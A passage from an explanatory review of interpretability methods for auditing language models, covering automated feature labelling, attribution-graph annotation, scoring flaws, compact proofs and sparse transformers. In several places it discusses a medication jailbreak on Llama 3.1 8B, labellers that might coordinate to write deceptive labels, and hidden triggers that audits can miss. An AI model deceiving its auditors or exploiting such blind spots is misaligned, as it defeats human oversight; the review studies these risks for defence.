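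| Pipeline | What the price covers | Per feature | For 30 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Label only | $0.0002 | $6,000 |
| *Semantic Regexes*, with GPT-4o | Label only | About $0.003 | About $90,000 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, with a small model | Label with four rounds of testing | $0.006 | $180,000 |
| *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* | Label and scores | $0.0235 | $705,000 |
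| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | Label and scores | About $0.09 | $2.8 million |

Even the most expensive of these automated options costs far less than human readers, who would cost $50 million or more. A company with the money to train a frontier model can also afford to label its features.

The pipeline works less well for some kinds of feature. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30 per cent were active no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15 per cent were never active, so the explainer has few or no examples to work from. Paulo and colleagues also expect it to do badly on features that respond to long passages, because the snippets are only 32 tokens long. Other features are easier to describe by their effects. One makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate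 it have no simple pattern.

The label also depends on which snippets the explainer is given. Using only the snippets with the strongest activity tends to produce a precise label that misses weaker cases, while a sample from the whole range often produces one that is too broad. An auditor might want both kinds of label for a suspicious feature.

### Annotating a graph

Labels alone don't give an auditor the short diagram that a researcher draws from an attribution graph. In their study of automated annotation, Patel and colleagues first had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each feature in a pruned graph from five snippets and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. The same model then sorted the descriptions into supernodes in three phases:

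1. It read the 50 most influential features and proposed named groups.
2. It went through the rest in batches of 50, adding each feature to a group, leaving it out or, rarely, starting a new group.
3. It reviewed the result, dropped irrelevant groups, merged groups that meant the same thing and moved misplaced features.

In each phase, the model also received the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, but not the graph's edges or each feature's layer and position. The pipeline therefore automates labelling and sorting, but leaves out the step people rely on, tracing backward from the output.

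A graph with 40 to 80 features cost about $0.05 to annotate, and one with around 585 cost about $0.60. An analyst who took one to two hours would cost $100 to $200.

Patel and colleagues judged the quality using the 15 graphs that people had annotated by hand. They had a language model describe each supernode, then gave a language-model judge two tests. In the feature test, the judge had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the supernode. In the text test, it had to pick the five snippets out of ten that activated features in the supernode.

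| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | Not given | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The feature test favours the pipeline because GPT-5 mini made its groups from written descriptions, and the judge then matched written descriptions to groups. People may have grouped two features because the features had similar connections, which would lower the human score. The text test is fairer because it uses the original snippets, and people and the pipeline did about equally well on it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, people scored 72.0 per cent and the full pipeline 70.9.

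In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues tested whether the groups included an intermediate step they already knew about. They wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half with a US state as that step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a group for the right state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature but the pipeline failed to group it, and in the last the graph had no such feature. Suppressing the state and country groups in the model lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it.

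This is a strong result for a five-cent method, but the task is easy. All the prompts have the same form, and the researchers knew in advance which group to look for. An auditor looking for a hidden goal would have neither advantage. The grouping instructions also give "containment verb" as an example of a group to dissolve, and every prompt contains the word "containing", so the team had probably tuned the instructions partly on prompts like these.

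### From 1,000 graphs to two

Patel and colleagues then tried the pipeline on prompts where they did not know what to expect. They took 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia snippets for which Gemma-2-2B predicted the right next word without giving it too high a probability. After the pipeline annotated every graph, GPT-5.4 rated each from 1 to 10 on five criteria, such as whether Gemma used an unstated intermediate concept or weighed several answers at once. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs to review themselves and found two of them interesting.

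One prompt was about a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model's next word was "Fork". Many active features concerned rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning to name a river. The other prompt asked which Academy Award a short film had won. The graph had a separate group for each of several award categories, as if the model were evaluating them in parallel.

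At 1.5 hours each, 1,000 graphs would take people 1,500 hours to read, or three quarters of a person-year. Reading ten takes 15 hours, so the pipeline saved up to 1,485 hours, or 99 per cent. The annotation cost about $50, and GPT-5.4's ratings incurred additional fees. Nobody would have read all 1,000 graphs by hand, however, so the pipeline is more accurately described as making a new kind of search feasible.

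The search saved time because nobody reviewed 990 of the graphs, and the researchers didn't report what those graphs contained. If 5 per cent were as interesting as the two that the researchers picked out, the search missed about 50 and found only 4 per cent of the total. To estimate how many it missed, a person could read 100 randomly chosen rejected graphs without knowing GPT-5.4's ratings. That would take 150 hours, a tenth of the time saved. If none of the 100 were interesting, the researchers could estimate that the search had missed no more than about 30.

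The two successes also need more work. Patel and colleagues cite the model's continuation as evidence for the river explanation, but they did not suppress the river features to see whether the model stopped writing "Fork". They present the pipeline as a source of hypotheses, and by that standard two good ones from 15 hours of reading is a fair result. An audit would need different criteria, because a graph in which a hidden goal slightly alters an ordinary answer might score low for interest. The rater also works from the labels, so a mislabelled feature can keep a graph out of the final ten.

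### Grouping features by what they do

Two other methods measure how features behave before grouping them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, work with neurons instead of learned features and make two lists for each one. The first records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and the second records how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely output. For any two neurons, let a be the similarity of their first lists and c the similarity of their second, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity on a prompt is

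2ac/(a + c)

This similarity is zero if either a or c is zero. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. They have similar inputs but opposite effects, so c is zero, which gives ADAG no basis for grouping them. Text examples alone might make them look identical. ADAG averages this similarity over many prompts, then groups the neurons with a clustering algorithm. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

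A language model then writes up to 20 candidate descriptions for each group, and a simulator picks the one that best predicts the measured lists. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with those of one human expert on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas prompt. On inputs, the average correlation was 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. On outputs, it was 0.81 for the model and 0.65 for the expert. The model had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts, judged by the same score used in the comparison.

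The researchers also studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. In this one, a hurried user tells Llama 3.1 8B that they have five pills left and can't remember which to take, and the model sometimes advises taking all five. ADAG sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups. The researchers then switched groups off, or doubled their activity, and counted harmful answers among 50 attempts. With no groups altered, 28 per cent of answers were harmful.

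| Automatic label | Harmful answers with the group off | With the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first row is impressive because 13 neurons account for much of the model's caution and the label describes them well. The last two labels are misleading. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what an auditor who trusted the labels would have expected. The groups are useful because each one changes the model's behaviour, but someone has to run the experiment to learn in which direction.

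Probe prompting, the method of Birardi and Paulo, tests features on new prompts. A language model lists the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short test prompts about them. The method then records where each feature is most active. In the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature peaks on "is", which could mean many things. In the test prompts it peaks on "is", "the" or "as", always just before the word "capital". The method therefore labels it as a feature that promotes "capital" as the next word.

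Fixed rules assign each feature to one of four roles, and features with the same role and name form a supernode. A reader who disagrees with a label can trace it to the rule that produced it, which isn't possible when a language model does the sorting. On the Dallas graph, the method grouped 458 of the 1,182 features, compared with 21 in the public human annotation. The completeness of the explanation rose from 0.70 to 0.83.

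The larger groups gave only slightly better control over the model. In the test that swaps other capitals for Austin, they worked for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 for the human groups.

Birardi and Paulo ran similar swaps in four subject areas:

| Subject | Pairs tested | Successful swaps | With random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books, from a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
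| Founders of companies, from a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters, from a painting | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These rates count a swap as successful if any of several combinations of groups worked, after a search for the best strength. The random features had the same advantages, so the labels clearly carry information. But the method does much worse on paintings than on capitals, the subject the researchers developed it for. They can't tell whether their grouping, the attribution graphs or the learned features cause the gap. The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words and don't transfer cleanly to French.

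The first step is the main concern for an audit, because the language model has to think of a concept before it can write a test prompt for it. It can easily guess that a question about Dallas involves Texas, but it may have no reason to suspect that a recommendation for soup involves flaws in reward models.

### High scores for uninformative labels

Arithmetic is a good test for a labeller because researchers know roughly how models add. One set of features estimates the size of the answer, and another looks up the last digits. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 additions and got groups with names such as "digit tokens", "plus signs" and "year digits". A language model sorted the names of all 1,885 groups and classified only 12 as describing any arithmetic mechanism.

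The groups still passed the automatic tests. On a sample of 20 graphs, the judge picked the right feature 87 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A group of features for the digit 4 is coherent and easy to recognise, but it does not help explain how the model adds. People caught their own mislabelled addition features only by plotting them against every sum, which this pipeline never does.

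The scores also have technical problems. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 on Neuronpedia. The website had cut its snippets so that the feature's strongest activity usually fell on the middle token. Chen's rule, which answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, scored 0.979 without using the label, where guessing would score 0.5. The language models that read the labels scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, but a simpler rule that only counts them scored almost as high, at 0.969.

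The language models may not have been using this clue, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen also tested 49 features on snippets cut at random places, where the clue is absent. One scorer's predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 when it used the right labels and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. The labels therefore do contain information, but a high score on the original test is poor evidence of it. Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best score that a rule can achieve without using the label.

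In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models by four methods, then repeated the scoring with different random draws of examples from the same text. The average scores were stable, but individual features' scores varied between draws. For three of the four methods, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict. A low score may therefore reflect an unlucky set of examples, so an auditor who rereads only the low-scoring labels could waste much of their time.

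### Finding the stage that failed

When a label is bad, the explainer may have missed a pattern, or the feature may have no pattern to find. Better instructions can help an explainer, but they can't fix a bad dictionary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool that helps people tell these cases apart. They describe automated labelling as a loop in which language models both write and judge the explanations, with no independent answer to check them against.

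In DECODE, the user works through three questions. Do two similar features split one concept arbitrarily? If not, do the labels fit the snippets? If they don't fit, is it because the explainers missed a pattern in spelling or word form, because they missed the topic or tone, or because the feature is noisy? For each feature, the user sees the snippets, the labels from three different language models, and the phrases on which the three agree. A simple classifier learns from the user's answers and applies them to the rest of the dictionary.

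Three researchers with interpretability experience each used the tool for about two hours on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. They spent 45 to 65 seconds on each feature in the last two steps. Few rates for reading features have been measured, and this one is close to the one minute assumed in the coverage calculations. But the researchers were judging existing labels, with a tool designed to make this fast.

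All three reached much the same overall diagnosis. After the classifier extended their answers, it classed 45 to 51 per cent of the features as well explained and 43 to 46 per cent as noisy. If that is right, most of the failures come from the SAE, and a better explainer would not fix them.

The diagnosis of any single feature is much less reliable. One author spent about eight hours making a reference set of 233 features, with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues scored the answers against this set, giving each of the five categories equal weight, with 1 as a perfect score. The experts' own answers scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the answers the classifier extended from them scored 0.23 to 0.29. Part of that gap arises because the reference set consists of ambiguous features, which the tool deliberately selects for people to look at. Still, two hours of expert judgement did not transfer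 well to features the experts hadn't seen.

A version that used only the automatic scores classed 58 per cent of the noisy features as well explained. In their sessions, the experts recognised 67 to 87 per cent of them as noisy. Combining the three experts' answers gave a score of 0.62, but mainly because every feature in the reference set then had at least one human answer. An auditor can't infer much from that score about the other 16,151 features.

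Some faults appear only when a person compares features. One feature responded to words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had a feature of its own. Both labels were accurate, so scoring them one at a time would not have revealed the odd split. Labels can also mislead people. One expert read the explainers' shared phrases before the snippets, and these later led the expert to change three verdicts to "well explained". The two experts who read the snippets first showed no such bias.

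### Validating a labeller once

A defender of automated labelling could accept all these errors and still argue that people need to check the labeller only once. Because the labeller is software, a few hundred hours of careful testing could support its use on every later dictionary. Mathematicians do something similar when they trust Lean's kernel to check a proof that nobody has read.

The reply works for average accuracy. If people checked 1,000 random labels at two minutes each, about the pace of the DECODE reference set, they would finish in 33 hours and know the error rate to within about three percentage points. The check is short enough to repeat for each new model, and they would need to repeat it because a labeller that does well on Gemma-2-2B may do worse on a larger model with more abstract features.

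But the kernel applies the same rules of logic to every proof, whereas a labeller's accuracy depends on the feature. Suppose 300 of 30 million features matter to an audit. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of containing even one of them, so the labeller could mislabel all 300 and still have excellent average accuracy. This is a practical concern because labellers have most trouble with features that are seldom active, respond to long passages or matter mainly for their effects. A feature that detects a rare trigger could have all three properties. In DECODE, too, the classifier was least reliable on the rarest kinds of failure, for which it sometimes had only two human examples.

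Using several labellers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three labellers mislabels 10 per cent of features, and their errors are independent, all three mislabel the same feature only once in 1,000. If half of each labeller's errors come from misleading snippets that would fool any reader, all three mislabel the same 5 per cent of features. For 30 million features, that is 1.5 million mistakes that comparing their labels would not reveal. Kim and colleagues add automatic scores as a second check for this reason, but the scorer is usually another language model, and in their study it was also one of the three explainers.

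Auditors can make the check more demanding by choosing the sample without using the labels. A computer can list features that are seldom active, that behave differently in conversations with an assistant, or that strongly affect the output. People could then check 200 from each list and estimate a separate error rate for each kind. Someone still has to decide, based on the purpose of the audit, which lists matter and how many errors are acceptable.

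A labeller might also be dishonest, particularly if it is a version of the model under audit. Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels for features. A validation set would miss this if the labeller labelled ordinary features honestly and lied about a few others.

Experiments on the model reduce the need to trust the labels. Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 swaps automatically, and the pill experiment exposed two misleading labels with 50 answers per setting. An auditor who uses labels to find leads can therefore tolerate many errors, because testing will usually expose a false lead. But an auditor can't test leads that the labeller missed. To rule out a hidden goal, an auditor would need a labeller with a very low error rate on the features that are hardest to sample, and none of these studies measured that error rate.

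## Theory and experiments on shorter explanations

Automated labelling has software read part of an explanation but doesn't shorten it. If researchers could shorten the explanation itself, auditors could read all of it. Pruning shortens attribution graphs, but a pruned graph accounts for less of what the model does. Some loss of this kind is mathematically unavoidable, though it need not affect the auditor's question.

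### Description length and fidelity

The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to write it down. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, which take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. A person could read 29 million words in a year, which carry about 150 million bits at about one bit per letter. A text with as much information as the parameter file would therefore take about 850 years to read. But the file may be longer than it needs to be, just as a file of a million zeros is much longer than the instruction "write a million zeros".

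Kolmogorov complexity allows for this. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes f. No one can calculate it in general, but it is still possible to prove things about it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. Among explanations with a complexity of at most k, the smallest possible error is

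ε(k) = min { error(f, g) : K(g) ≤ k }

The error measures fidelity, or how closely the explanation matches the model. It can be an average over typical inputs or the worst case over all inputs. Raising k adds explanations to choose from, so ε(k) never goes up.

Rao proves that an explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. Suppose the explanation g is simpler than the model f but gives the same output on every input. The shortest program for g then also computes f, so K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, can't be larger than K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

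Errors on a few inputs may not matter, and allowing them can make an explanation much shorter. For example, a model might correctly tell whether any number is even, except for 1,000 numbers that follow no pattern. A full description has to list all 1,000, whereas "it checks whether the number is even" is very short and wrong only on those. Auditors also tend to ask about a small part of what a model does. Someone who wants to know whether a model sabotages code doesn't need to know how it writes poems. Rao shows that narrowing the range of inputs never increases the error of the best explanation of a given complexity, because the largest error within part of the range can't exceed the largest error over the whole.

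However, the theorem does not identify which inputs the explanation gets wrong. A secret trigger of ten words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 166 bits to specify, and an explanation that leaves it out still matches the model on almost every prompt. Including the trigger would make the explanation hardly any longer, but the auditor would have to find it first.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the model's performance into the trade-off. They prove that, apart from small terms,

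L + E ≥ C

Here L is how badly the model predicts the true answer, measured in bits. E is the length of an explanation from which one could compute the probability of every output, and C is the average number of bits needed to specify the answer once the question is known. If answers are complex and the model predicts them well, E must be large. But C can't exceed the length of an answer by more than a small constant, so if answers are a page long, the inequality rules out only explanations shorter than about a page. Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to explain just the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

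### Proofs about tiny transformers

Auditors also need a way to tell whether a short explanation is right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judged explanations by what they helped to prove. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier program takes a model's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's performance. A good explanation should lead to a high minimum and let the program run quickly.

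Gross and his team trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models got 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs right. The short explanation is that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the number with the most weight.

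The simplest proof runs the model on every input, which requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof uses the fact that if one of these models is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the related inputs with four. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation. For instance, they treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst about which of them appear.

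| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up effects | About 2 million | 34.9% |

So understanding the models cut the work by a factor of 4 million with a modest loss of guaranteed accuracy, and by a further factor of 16 with a much larger loss. The guarantee falls because the proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. A guaranteed minimum of 95.3 per cent allows about 790,000 wrong answers, whereas the models gave about 13,000 on average. At the same proof length, models that fitted the explanation more closely had higher guarantees, so the method can be used to grade explanations. It would be less useful against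 a hidden trigger, because a high minimum for average accuracy can't rule out a single bad input.

Gross and colleagues also found a problem that gets worse with size. Part of the attention calculation is a product of several matrices, and a very simple approximation to the whole product had only a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee became worthless. The errors in the real model mostly don't combine this way, and the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation for why.

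### Proofs and checks for larger models

Later researchers have extended compact proofs to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. It gives meaningful guarantees for a large fraction of the models it studies. The failed proofs were also informative, because many of the remaining models turned out not to fit the explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with MLPs, which the original study left out. It aims to check an MLP by going through its weights once instead of running it on every input.

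All of this required people to write a proof for each kind of model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a network like an SAE whose features describe many layers at once. The recipe works through the model one layer at a time. If ε is the error in the features' account of a layer, the error at layer l satisfies

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + rₗ

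where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and rₗ is the new error at that layer. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01 and could double any earlier error. After 20 layers, the bound is more than 10,000. The true error could still be tiny, but the proof can't show it. The recipe gives meaningful bounds for a single MLP layer in a model that writes simple stories, and none for the full model.

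The researchers reduced the new errors by training the crosscoder with an added penalty for several features acting on the same neuron at once. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63 per cent of what the full set of features achieved, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. This would help auditors as well as proofs, since auditors could largely ignore the weaker features.

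In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether short explanations stay the same when a prompt is reworded. They used lists of the 20 most active features, which are about as short as an explanation of a prompt can get. In one example, the list for a request about cultivating a pathogen concerned pathogens, but after a small change of wording it concerned workplace culture. When they replaced one word with a synonym in prompts to five families of small models, roughly 11 to 18 of the top 20 features stayed the same on average, depending on the model and the dictionary. After a full paraphrase, roughly 5 to 14 did.

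Some of this change is correct, because GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21 per cent of the one-word substitutions. To separate the dictionary's errors from the model's, Ladner and Althoff used software that proves an upper limit on the reconstruction error for every input in a region around the original prompt. Retraining an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 to take this limit into account reduced the limit by about 90 per cent and cut the number of active features by 81 per cent, to about 14. But they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive rewording, and their software can't yet handle a full model.

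Even very small models can be hard to explain completely. *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory. ARC judges an explanation partly by whether it lets someone estimate a model's performance as accurately as testing the model on random inputs would, with the same amount of computing. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to meet this standard for most of the larger models in the collection, including one with 432 parameters. In August 2026, the abstract of a talk listed by the NSF Mathematical Sciences Institutes (2026) still described models with dozens to hundreds of parameters as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

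ARC has done better with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that ARC's estimates for wide networks with random weights are significantly more accurate than random sampling, and that ARC has also demonstrated estimates of very low probabilities. If this worked for trained models, it could address the rare behaviour that sampling misses. Random weights are an easier case because the network hasn't learned anything that needs explaining.

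### Models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train models that would be easier to explain. In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. The researchers trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

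They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

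The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the mark's type from the second. Unlike an attribution graph, this explanation includes the attention step and covers every prompt of the same kind.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. An auditor would want this kind of help from an explanation, because it led the researchers to a failure on prompts that nobody had tried.

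A small circuit took longer to study than an attribution graph. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent roughly a researcher-day on each. That time included testing the model and removing unnecessary nodes. The estimate of one to two hours per attribution graph excludes both. At one circuit a day, with each circuit explaining one task, an analyst would explain about 250 tasks a year. Each explanation would cover many prompts, but the tasks are far simpler than anything an auditor is likely to ask about.

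These circuits would also be harder to find without knowing the task in advance. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think a person could work out the components' purpose from the connections alone. In the bracket circuit, six components have 283 connections, and other parts that the simplified account leaves out have 1,217 more. The researchers doubt that anyone could make progress on this circuit without examples of the task.

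A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The team doesn't expect sparse models to ever match frontier models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

To get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate between the two models' activity at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, so this is an early result.

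*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had their own explanation, a far larger fraction than in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. But explaining smaller units doesn't necessarily reduce the total reading time. At one minute per weight, 10 million nonzero weights would take 83 person-years.

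### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Neuron circuits don't require training a special model or a feature dictionary. Arora and colleagues found that they can be about as small as circuits of SAE features, but this result depended on where the neurons were measured. Earlier studies had mostly used the output of an MLP, after the model has mixed its neurons' activity. Measuring the activity just before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With this change and the better scoring method, about 200 neurons could reproduce the choice of singular or plural verbs almost perfectly.

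A dictionary of neurons would be short by the standards of this field. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, which one person working full-time could read in under four years at one minute each. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model. The connections between them are a bigger obstacle. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to preserve more than 80 per cent of the model's performance on verbs. Reading the connections for this one rule of grammar would take ten months of full-time work at one minute each.

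Arora and colleagues also traced a version of the Dallas question in Llama. An automatic search selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and when the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. It is encouraging that a different method found the same explanation in a different model. But the researchers already knew which groups to expect when they chose the 23, and an auditor studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have to consider all 257. At two minutes per neuron, that would take nearly nine hours, compared with about 46 minutes for the 23. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

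### Explanations in prose

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) criticizes SAEs and attribution graphs for producing output that is itself complicated. A natural language autoencoder produces text directly. It consists of two language models. One reads the list of numbers that represents a model's activity at one token and describes them in ordinary language. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Anthropic trained the two together by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the rebuilt numbers were close to the originals. No one has to label features, and the reader needs no special interface.

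The amount of reading depends on how long the descriptions are and how many tokens an auditor selects. At 100 words each, descriptions for every token of a 1,000-token answer would total 100,000 words, or about seven hours at normal reading speed. Attribution graphs for the same answer would take 1,500 hours. A person could therefore read even a complete set of descriptions, at least for one layer and one answer.

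The text has to leave a lot out. A hundred words of English carry about 500 bits, while a list of 5,120 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 82,000. Many of those bits may be unimportant, and the second model can predict others from what tends to go together. It is less likely to predict a concept that has no obvious place in the conversation, which is the kind of lead an auditor most wants.

Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that every statement in the text is true. If a false detail doesn't affect the second model's reconstruction, it doesn't lower the score, so training does little to stop the first model from including it. Researchers therefore also test whether the descriptions are useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with access to the descriptions beat agents with other tools at investigating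 a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without that model's training data. But the descriptions did not help in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment on changed prompts.

### Whether large models have short explanations

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. They blame "a flawed foundational assumption" that people can reduce a system this complex to mechanisms they can follow. As a sign of growing doubt, they mention that Google DeepMind had recently deprioritised this kind of research.

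Their verdict on past work is too harsh. Lindsey and colleagues used features to find and then weaken a hidden goal, and OpenAI's researchers used a circuit of a few parts to predict a failure in models. DeepMind itself later released Gemma Scope 2 at the end of 2025. But each success concerned one prompt, task or suspected goal, and the doubt about explaining whole models is much harder to answer. ARC's models are millions of times smaller than a modern language model and still have not been fully explained. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

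Rao's theorem can't settle this, because it doesn't establish how complex any actual model is. Low Kolmogorov complexity wouldn't be enough either. The shortest program that computes the model might be unreadable, and its parts might not correspond to anything a person has a word for.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends trying to understand models completely. It argues that rigorous work on small models may reveal patterns that recur in larger ones, making the larger ones easier to study. For example, an interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would teach researchers a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. On this view, sparse models are worth building even if they never match frontier models. The essay acknowledges that full understanding might be impossible and presents the research as a major risk with a large potential benefit.

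The bracket trick supports this argument, since a weakness found in a sparse model also appeared in dense ones. But it is only one example, and the models were of similar ability. Gao and colleagues want to build a series of interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 model. Even if they succeeded, auditors would still have to assume that the same patterns explain models many generations newer.

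A more modest aim is to explain only what matters. Suzuki and Wang recommend this on theoretical grounds, and Gao and colleagues propose it as a way to save computing power by "seeking to understand less". Gao's group suggests training a sparse model to match a frontier model on a narrow range of prompts, such as those involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. A narrow explanation suits an auditor with a few hundred hours much better than a full account of the model, and most successes so far have been of this kind.

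The weakness of the narrow aim is that someone has to choose the prompts. Some components in the string circuit had a simple meaning on the test prompts but responded to other things elsewhere in the training data. A short, correct explanation of how a model handles 1,000 prompts about deception could still fail to apply to the prompt on which the model deceives someone.
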